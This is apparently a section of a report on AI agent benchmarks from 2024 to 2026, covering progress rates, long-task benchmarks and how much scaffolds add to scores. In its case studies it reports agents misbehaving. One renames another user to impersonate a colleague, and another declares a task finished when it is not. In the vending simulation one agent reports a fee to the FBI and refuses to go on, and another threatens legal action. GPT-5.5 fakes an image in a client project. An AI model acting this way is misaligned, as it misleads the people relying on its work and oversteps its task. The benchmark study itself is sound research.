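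GPT-4 completed 42.4% of the AgentBench shell tasks, compared with 14.41% of WebArena tasks and 12.24% of OSWorld tasks. The shell tasks were probably shorter, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. A 42.4% success rate over eight steps corresponds to 90% reliability per step, while WebArena's 14.41% over ten steps corresponds to 82%. Within OSWorld, GPT-4 did best on operating-system tasks, many of which need only a few typed commands.

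Later agents also tended to use text when they had the choice. GPT-5.5, for instance, did most of its work on OSWorld 2.0 without the graphical interface. In Webwright, the closest thing to a controlled comparison, GPT-5.4 did better on the same websites by writing short programs than by clicking.

Command-line agents had a head start over screen-based agents, but they did not improve faster. From August 2025 to April 2026, the log-odds of success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by 0.18 a month in the fixed scaffold. On OSWorld-Verified, the best single model went from 43.9% in July 2025 to 80.4% in April 2026, which is also a log-odds gain of 0.18 a month. The OSWorld-Verified agents worked through the screen without a separate tool for running code, although they could still open a terminal with the mouse.

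Results on the newest benchmarks are mixed. The table pairs scores on version 4.0 with success rates on OSWorld 2.0. The OSWorld 2.0 scores of Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 come from Snorkel AI, and the others appeared in the section on desktop control.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.6% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9% | 44.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 42.8% |
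| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 48.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.5% | 39.3% |

Anthropic's models improved somewhat faster on the command line than on the desktop in the summer of 2026. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the log-odds of success rose by 1.8 on the command line and 1.3 on the desktop. The desktop figure is less certain because the XLANG Lab revised the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in the meantime. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 shows the opposite pattern and is far better on the desktop. A developer's training priorities can evidently matter more than the type of interface.

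The scores themselves are not very informative, because each benchmark's designers decide how hard it is. Opus 5 scored 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, slightly below its 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0. With longer time limits on the terminal tasks, it scored about ten points higher than on OSWorld 2.0.

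## Simulated workplaces and long-running tasks, late 2024 to 2026

Some benchmarks test agents on a whole piece of work, such as running a vending machine for months or delivering a freelance project that took a professional several days. Scores on them started very low. In October 2025 the best agent finished 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index well enough for a paying client, and by November 2026 the best agent finished 41.3%. Scores on most short-task benchmarks rose more slowly at the time, but this gain depends heavily on one model.

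### TheAgentCompany: a simulated software firm

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 175 tasks in a simulated software start-up. The agent has a browser, a code editor and a command line, and it can use the company's internal websites for code, shared documents, project planning and chatting with colleagues. A language model plays each colleague, who has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. Some tasks need information that only a colleague can give.

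To choose the tasks, Xu and colleagues searched a US government database of occupations for well-paid jobs that many people do, leaving out those that need physical work. Twenty students, engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks and their checks.

Each task has checkpoints worth points. In one software task, the agent has to download the JanusGraph database's code, build it and start a server that answers web requests. A script checks each part. In a finance task, the last checkpoint requires the agent to contact the right finance director about unclear details. A language model judges checkpoints like this one.

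The partial score for a task is half the share of points the agent earned, plus 50 percentage points if it earned them all. An agent that earns nine of ten points gets 45%. This formula makes the partial scores look lower than those on OSWorld 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 39.3%. By this formula, it earned about 48% of the points on average, and about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed.

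The first tests, in late 2024, used an older version of the OpenHands scaffold. The best score with that version was 24.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, ran on a newer version, so its six-point gain reflects both a better model and a better scaffold. Scores for later models are hard to find, and Xu and colleagues could not afford a human baseline. The benchmark is therefore more useful for showing how agents fail than for tracking their progress.

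Agents did best on software tasks, which many people would find the hardest. Many models completed no tasks in data science, administration or finance, where the work included filling in spreadsheets, reading scanned documents and collecting information from several people. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers had focused on coding, which has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative records private.

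Agents made some mistakes that people rarely make. One agent asked its colleague Alex whom it should introduce itself to next, and Alex named Chen Xinyi on the front-end team. The agent never wrote to her and treated the task as finished. In another task, the agent couldn't find the right person in the chat, so it renamed a different user to the name it was looking for. A welcome pop-up on the document site also stopped many runs, because the OpenHands agent browsed using text and couldn't find the button to close it.

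Splitting the work between agents lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 8.6% as a single agent to 4.0% in OWL RolePlay, a scaffold in which a main agent hands browsing to a specialist. The specialist often ran out of steps, and when the main agent sent it back with a revised plan, it often failed to resume where it had stopped. Dividing the work later helped on AndroidWorld, where some of the agents only tracked progress.

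### Vending-Bench: months of simple decisions

TheAgentCompany's tasks are hard because they involve many skills. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, tests whether agents can keep doing an easy task for a long time. The agent has to run a simulated vending machine at a profit.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks up wholesalers on the web, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a second agent does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each wholesaler. A formula decides how much customers buy, based on the price, the choice of products, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

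A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model's context holds only the most recent 30,000, so the agent has to write down anything it will need later. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting its cash, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale price.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who didn't know the task played the agent's part for five hours.

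| Agent | Mean net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | Still selling on day 67, when the run ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 | 15 |
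| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 65 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked daily sales of each product and noticed that it sold more at weekends, a pattern the human player did not discover. In its worst run, it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within days in four of its five runs, but the fifth went well enough to raise its mean across all five above the $500 it started with.

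Most of the collapses began with the same small error. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. A person would have waited or looked again later, but the agents treated the problem as a disaster:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to executives who didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on.
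- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's.
- o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

Recoveries were rare. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped doing anything useful for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked and made some sales.

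### Why a money score is not a percentage

Net worth has no known maximum, although one must exist because the machine has only twelve slots and a limited number of customers. Without that figure, net worth can't be converted into a success rate, so it's impossible to calculate log-odds. Backlund and Petersson would consider the benchmark saturated when models earn a lot with little difference between runs, which is a matter of judgement.

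Comparing an agent's net worth with the person's can also mislead, because net worth includes the starting money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the person both started with $500, and Claude's mean net worth was 2.6 times the person's, but its profit was five times as high. An agent that started with $2,500 and did nothing for a month would have ended with about $2,440, more than either of them. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared units sold when they varied the starting money.

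An agent might double its net worth without doubling its skill, for example by finding one cheaper supplier. Net worth also includes goods that the agent may never sell. In its run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products while it had plenty in storage. A different run was the only one of its five to end with more than $500 in cash.

Andon Labs changed Vending-Bench later in 2025. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark, Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in a version called Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. In the first version, o3-mini lasted longest, at 222 days. A full year gives an equally good agent more time to earn money, so dollar amounts from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

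Other teams have since simulated larger businesses, including a supermarket (RetailBench) and up to four online stores that share a warehouse (E-Commerce Bench). *AutoVend* points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well, and some of the newer benchmarks trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### The Remote Labor Index: paid projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses paid freelance work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI bought samples of past projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork. After removing unsuitable projects, they kept 240 in fields such as product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The freelancers had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9.

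The agent receives the client's brief and the input files, and must produce the finished work. One brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voice recording. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed scoring rubrics, but an agent could meet every item and still deliver something unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

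The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The index also counts dollars earned, up to $143,991, the total the freelancers charged for all the projects.

| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
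| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November results come from a leaderboard dated 10 November, as reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score, 20.8%, about half of Fable 5.2's record.

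The Center for AI Safety first published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the score would still have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 missing projects. The corrected score of 15.8% is consistent with three successes among those 22.

The set-up also changed between the early scores and the July scores. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor when needed and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it. It capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more per token. Some of the rise from 4.2% to 8.3% or 15.8% must come from these changes, and no one has published a test of the older models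 under the new conditions.

Agents' success depends strongly on the type of work. According to Welingelichte Kringen, they do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data collection. They struggle when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. Programming projects also often fail, which is surprising given how well agents do on coding benchmarks.

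These projects cover only part of a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client. In their review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could replace whole digital professions.

### Other long tasks of 2026

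Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results on 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes, drawn from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and the next four systems have between 41.8% and 43.4%. The gap between first and fifth is five tasks, which is too small to interpret given a standard error of about 4.5 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's partial score is 77.4%, so it gets most of the way through many tasks that it doesn't finish, as agents also do on OSWorld 2.0.

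The top systems differ more in speed than in tasks passed. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the same number of tasks, but Kimi took 61 hours for the whole set, roughly half an hour per task, while Opus took 177 hours, roughly an hour and a half per task.

WeaveBench has 114 long tasks that mix work on the screen with work on the command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* reports the benchmark's official scores, including those of five OpenAI models that ran in the same scaffold, OpenClaw. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 1.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex 6.1%, GPT-5.3-Codex 18.4%, GPT-5.4 22.8% and GPT-5.5 33.3%. OpenAI released all five between November 2025 and April 2026.

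### Did agents improve more slowly on long tasks?

Agents seemed to be making little progress on long tasks when the Remote Labor Index launched, but that has since changed. At the time, Mazeika and colleagues noted that the best models were already close to professionals on GDPval, a set of shorter tasks such as writing and office work, while the best agent could finish only six of 240 complete projects.

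| Benchmark | Period | Change | Points a year | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 38 | 0.27 |
| The same, without Fable 5.2 | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 21.3% | 18 | 0.19 |
| OSWorld-Verified, single models | October 2025 to August 2026 | 62.9% to 86.0% | 28 | 0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, fixed scaffold | August 2025 to April 2026 | 37.1% to 73.2% | 51 | 0.18 |
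| WebArena | February 2025 to February 2026 | 61.7% to 73.2% | 12 | 0.04 |

In log-odds, agents improved at least as fast on freelance projects as on short tasks, even when the best model is excluded. The rate on freelance projects is uncertain because the first agent finished only six. If it had finished eight, the rate would be 0.24 a month, and if it had finished four, 0.30. OpenAI's models improved by about 0.6 a month on WeaveBench, but the first model in that series finished only two tasks. From GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, the rate is about 0.3.

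The score rose only 1.7 percentage points at first, from 2.5% to 4.2%, but that meant agents finished two-thirds more projects. The Center for AI Safety says the score has been doubling every three months, which matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, or about four doublings in a little over twelve months. This pace can't last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

Scores are low partly because human graders are strict. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a grader could tell that the picture didn't come from the 3D model only by opening the model. Part of the apparent gap between long projects and short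 tasks therefore comes from who checks the work. Strict grading lowers every score, but if the standard stays constant, it shouldn't by itself slow the rise in scores.

The index also measures only whether an agent matches the original freelancer. A second freelancer would presumably fall short on some projects too, so 100% may not be the right score to compare agents against.

Long benchmarks also get fewer attempts. One run of the Remote Labor Index costs up to $12,000 at the spending cap, or $36,000 for Fable 5, excluding evaluators' pay. The organisers run the tests themselves. On GAIA, developers have submitted thousands of results and could tune their agents between attempts. The long-task records are therefore probably lower than they would be with similar effort, but they depend less on luck and tuning.

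It's harder to tell how much developers' lack of attention mattered. Agents in TheAgentCompany did far better at coding than at office work, which suggests that it mattered in 2024 and early 2025. Scores on the Remote Labor Index jumped after the organisers supplied professional software and more time, so earlier agents may have been poorly equipped. On balance, the low scores of 2025 came from a combination of hard tasks, strict judges and weak set-ups, and there is little sign that improvement has slowed since.

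Task length may matter less than it seems. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the freelancers needed and found that agents did no worse on the longer ones. Success fell with length on OSWorld 2.0 and METR's software tasks, but the freelance projects vary so much in kind that length hardly predicts difficulty. An agent might write code that would take a person days and still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

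### Losing track of what has happened

Researchers first looked at memory to explain why long runs fail. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of recent history, and agents with more history did worse. They also found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day each model's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped, so they concluded that full memory alone couldn't explain the collapses.

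That correlation is weak evidence because it covers only nine models, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is far from the rest. Without that model, the correlation is 0.81. This doesn't prove that memory was the cause either, since a model that stops early also fills its memory differently. Better evidence against memory as the cause is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

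A better explanation for the collapses is that the agent acted on a wrong record of the situation. It treated the goods as having arrived, and everything it did next followed from that. *LongHorizon-Harness* tests a scaffold meant to prevent this. A manager keeps a written list of what the task requires and what has been done. It gives one piece of work at a time to an executor, which starts with an empty history. An auditor with read-only access then checks the result, and only what the auditor confirms goes on the list.

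| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary scaffold | With manager and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, about 35 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

The gains on OSWorld 2.0 are small in number, from three tasks to nine for Qwen and from seven to twelve for Claude. On WeaveBench the gain is 33 tasks. Both WeaveBench runs used the same permissions, which were more generous than in the official tests. The model was the same in each pair, so poor record-keeping or checking must have caused many of the failures. The experiment can't separate the two because the scaffold changes both.

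Agents probably abandon long tasks less often now than in Vending-Bench, where several did. The XLANG Lab reports that agents on OSWorld 2.0 missed new messages or kept following old rules, but it doesn't describe any that abandoned the task.

### Not checking finished work

In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet regularly asked its helper what it had done. Other models generally gave an instruction and moved on, and they earned less. This is early evidence that checking helps, but it comes from only a few models, and Sonnet may have done better for other reasons.

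The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. In its tests, a critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, and the agent revises until the critic approves or the money runs out. The Center reports that this improves the results, but gives no scores for agents working without the critic.

Agents still rarely check their work unless the scaffold requires it, as their runs on OSWorld 2.0 showed. This weakness has eased mostly because developers now build checks into the scaffold.

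### Lost constraints

Agents fail some tasks because they must satisfy many conditions at once. In TravelPlanner, GPT-4 met each individual condition far more often than it produced an acceptable itinerary. Albayaydh and colleagues report that it lost track of which conditions it had already met, neglected the overall task while working on one part, or failed to look up information when needed. They also cite evidence that making a model larger doesn't by itself close the gap between solving the parts of a task and solving the whole.

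Tasks are harder still when conditions change partway through. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, the purchase-order agent kept to an outdated budget. Newer models forget less, but their partial scores are still much higher than their success rates. On Agents' Last Exam, the leading agent had a partial score of 77.4% but a success rate of only 45.9%, because it often missed at least one requirement.

### Reluctance to ask

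When a request is missing details, an agent can ask for them or guess. NoisyToolBench tested this by giving models unclear instructions for calling software functions. Albayaydh and colleagues report that models tended to invent plausible values for missing details instead of asking. One explanation is that language models learn to predict the next piece of text, so they tend to fill gaps in a request.

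Most models struggled with tasks in TheAgentCompany that involved the chat, partly because agents didn't act on the answers they got. Most single models also did badly on the MobileWorld phone tasks that required asking the user for missing information. Practice may help, since Alibaba's agent later scored far higher on MobileWorld as a whole, but that score doesn't show how it did on those tasks. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test whether agents can ask for missing information, because its briefs contain everything the freelancer needed.

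## How much came from scaffolds and how much from models

Most record scores since 2023 were set by a model and a scaffold together, and developers often changed both between records. Tests that changed only one at a time show that in 2025 a good scaffold could more than double a model's score on desktop tasks. By 2026, a better scaffold typically added 3 to 10 percentage points on the established benchmarks. It could still add much more on long tasks, and some models did very badly in a scaffold that didn't suit them.

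### Splitting one gain in two

The simplest way to split a gain is to put the old model in the new scaffold and then replace the model. Yutori's copy of the verified OSWorld scores allows this for runs of up to 100 steps:

| Agent | What changed | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | | 23.0% | |
| o3 in GTA1 | The scaffold | 53.1% | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 in GTA1 | The model | 63.4% | 10.3 |

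"Alone" here means that the model runs in a simple loop that sends it screenshots and carries out its actions. By this calculation, the scaffold accounts for about three-quarters of the 40.4 points. The share is nearly the same in log-odds (1.33 of 1.76).

But besides prompts and control logic, GTA1 includes a second model that its developers trained to find the right place to click, and it can run code. Some of the 30.1 points therefore came from a better model, though not from the one that did the planning.

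Code execution probably mattered less than the clicking model. Like GTA1, Jedi and Agent S2.5 pair o3 with a separate clicking model, but neither had a tool for running code. They scored 51.0% and 56.0% at the same step budget, close to GTA1's 53.1%. o3 could presumably plan many desktop tasks that it couldn't carry out because its clicks missed.

### Why the order matters

The verified list has no score for GPT-5 alone, so it's impossible to change the model first and the scaffold second. This is possible for GPT-4o and o3 with Jedi, using the XLANG Lab's figure of about 5% for GPT-4o alone:

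| | Alone | In Jedi | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 5% | 29.3% | 24.3 |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 28.0 |
| Gain from the model | 18.0 | 21.7 | |

Moving from GPT-4o alone to o3 in Jedi raises the score by 46 points. The scaffold accounts for 24.3 of those points (53%) if it is added before the model is changed, and 28.0 (61%) if it is added after. The 3.7-point difference is the interaction between scaffold and model, and neither order is more correct. Averaging the two orders attributes 57% of the gain to the scaffold.

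The order in which the scaffold and model change matters more in log-odds, where the scaffold accounts for 69% of the gain if it changes first and 42% if it changes second. Jedi raised o3's score by more points than GPT-4o's, but it multiplied GPT-4o's odds of success by nearly eight and o3's by three and a half. So the choice between points and odds can determine whether scaffolds help weak or strong models more.

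The scaffold's share also depends on the step budget. With 15 steps, o3 scored 9.1% alone and 42.4% in Jedi. The XLANG Lab doesn't specify whether GPT-4o's 5% is also for 15 steps. If it is, the scaffold accounts for between 58% and 89% of the gain in points.

### When the interaction is nearly the whole effect

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, gives a general formula for splitting scores. The score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on one run is

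*y* = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ + *ε*

where *μ* is the average of all scores, *α*ₘ is how far the model's average lies above or below *μ*, *β*ₕ is the same for the scaffold, *γ*ₘₕ is the interaction and *ε* is the variation between runs.

Official WeaveBench results, which *LongHorizon-Harness* reproduces, show how large the interaction can be. Each model ran in both developers' command-line agents:

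| | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Codex (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 35.1% |

The four scores average 26.1%. Opus averages 1.1 points above that and GPT-5.5 1.1 points below, while the two scaffolds average about two points above and below it. The interaction between model and scaffold shifts each score by about 12 points and accounts for 97% of the variance among the four. Each model does well only in its own developer's scaffold, so it makes little sense here to ask whether the model or the scaffold contributed more.

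In OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, the two models scored 35.1% and 33.3%. Developers probably train their models to work in their own scaffolds, which would explain the pattern, but these scores can't confirm it.

### Larger step budgets

Some of the gains that look like better models or scaffolds come from letting agents take more steps. These are verified OSWorld scores for the same agents at three budgets:

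| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 in Jedi | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o in Jedi | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

o3 alone gained 1.09 in log-odds between 15 and 100 steps, without any change to the model or scaffold. That equals about eight months of progress at the average rate for single models on OSWorld.

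Extra steps helped only some agents. GPT-4o in Jedi gained almost nothing, presumably because it kept failing in the same way. Most agents gained much more between 15 and 50 steps than between 50 and 100. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped slightly at 100 steps, possibly by chance, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained another 4.8 points, so newer models may make better use of long runs.

Agents with the same step budget may also use different amounts of computation. A scaffold may call several models before each action, so 15 steps with a scaffold may take more computation than 15 steps by a single model.

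### Choosing among several attempts

The verified OSWorld list has scores for Agent S3, from the company Simular, both with one attempt per task and with a choice among ten:

| Model in Agent S3 | One attempt | Best of ten, as chosen by the system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 72.6% (GPT-5 also took part) |

Making ten attempts instead of one raised the score about twice as much as switching from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, whichever change is counted first, but it took roughly ten times the computation. The extra attempts add 7.3 points with GPT-5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.5, while the newer model adds 3.4 points with one attempt and 2.7 with ten. The one-attempt scores are averages over ten runs for GPT-5 and five for Opus 4.5, so luck explains little of the difference.

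The gain from choosing among several attempts can't exceed the share of tasks that an agent completes in some attempts but not in others. For *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran a plain web agent three times on 187 shopping tasks from WebArena. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 47.8% of the tasks on average and 54.0% at least once, so a perfect judge choosing among the three attempts would have added 6.2 points. With GPT-5.4 mini, a weaker model, the judge would have added 8.0 points.

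### How much a scaffold added in 2026

Scaffolds helped the newer models less than they helped o3. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, which can also run code. That gain is 0.53 in log-odds, compared with 1.33 for o3 in GTA1. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but Anthropic had trained its models to use computers, while o3 had no such training.

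The choice of scaffold still mattered. With 100 steps and one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in Agent S3, 67.1% in UiPath's Screen Agent, 74.5% in Lenovo's HIPPO Agent and 76.3% in VLAA-GUI, a university project. Having a tool for running code doesn't explain the range, since Agent S3 had one and scored lower than Screen Agent, which didn't.

On the command line, the fairest comparison comes from the Terminal-Bench team, which ran six models on version 2.1 in both their developers' scaffolds and its own plain scaffold, Terminus 2:

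| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. Even if it's real, it is 0.18 in log-odds, or about one month of progress at the rate models improved in Terminus 2.

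Google's own scaffold made Gemini 3 Pro do worse, by more than the margins of error. The choice of scaffold also changes the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.4 points in Google's scaffold but leads it by 4.1 points in Terminus 2. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of three models on several benchmarks including Terminal-Bench 2, also found that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models.

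The model accounts for three-quarters of the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas on OSWorld GTA1 accounted for that share. In the Terminus 2 scaffold, the score rose from 37.1% with GPT-5 to 73.2% with GPT-5.5, a gain of 36.1 points. The best published score for GPT-5.5, in another team's scaffold, is 84.7%, or 11.5 points more. The testers differed, however, and GPT-5 has no score in the better scaffold. Scaffolds probably added less on the command line because models could already type commands, while on the desktop o3 needed help with clicking.

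### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Public leaderboards rarely include every combination of model and scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran all 15 combinations of five models and three scaffolds on the 139 public Level 1 and Level 2 questions, with three attempts per question. Starace, an independent researcher, had registered his predictions in advance. The scaffolds were:

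- a simple loop, in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result;
- a planner, an actor and a rater, in which the rater checks the answer and can send the work back;
- a planner and an executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The same model played every role within a run. These are the scores on the harder Level 2 questions:

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap without runs hit by a software fault |
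|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Once he left out the faulty runs, this was true of the Claude models at Level 1, where the gaps between scaffolds were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. GPT-5.5 had small gaps at both levels, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, another top model, gained 17 points from the best scaffold at Level 2.

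The best scaffold also differed between models. Haiku scored roughly twice as high with the rater as with the planner and executor, but Gemini scored 11 points higher without the rater.

Three features of the experiment limit the conclusions:

- **Unequal tools.** The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with the simple loop therefore measure the tools as well as the structure. The planner-actor-rater and planner-executor scaffolds had the same tools, and the gap between them at Level 2 was 2 to 4 points for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5, but 11 for Gemini and 20 for Haiku.
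- **A software fault.** Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own software library didn't recognise, and 314 runs ended early. The fault hit only Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners. Counting these runs as failures makes those scaffolds look worse than they are.
- **No reasoning mode.** Starace had planned to switch reasoning on but left it off to control costs. Some of the benefit of a separate planner might disappear if the model could reason at length before acting.

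The 28-point gap for Opus is probably too large because it leaves out the runs that hit the fault. The fault occurred when an agent tried to open a web address that the software had removed when it shortened the history, so it probably affected longer runs more often. If those runs were also on harder questions, leaving them out raises the scores of the two scaffolds with planners. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

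The simple loop used 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 8.8 for the planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for the planner and executor. After a tool error, the simple loop reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater and 51% for the planner and executor. Planning may have made the work more efficient, but a browser also needs more calls than a search tool to find the same page.

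### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard adds

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to make such comparisons routine. Their first round covered nine models and nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. The software runs any scaffold that can take a task and return an answer, and it records the cost and every model call. For several benchmarks, the leaderboard includes both a specialised scaffold and a general-purpose one.

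The two scaffolds for Online-Mind2Web, the set of 300 tasks on live websites, work differently. SeeAct chooses actions mainly from screenshots, while Browser Use controls the browser through automation software. The leaderboard's *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* pages have ten model settings in common, including these:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use | Cost in SeeAct | Cost in Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
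| GPT-5 | 42.33% | 32.00% | $171 | $736 |
| o3 | 39.00% | 29.00% | $259 | $372 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 31.67% | 18.33% | $162 | $201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.67% | 40.00% | $246 | $1,577 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.33% | 38.33% | $292 | $926 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.33% | 36.33% | $271 | $237 |

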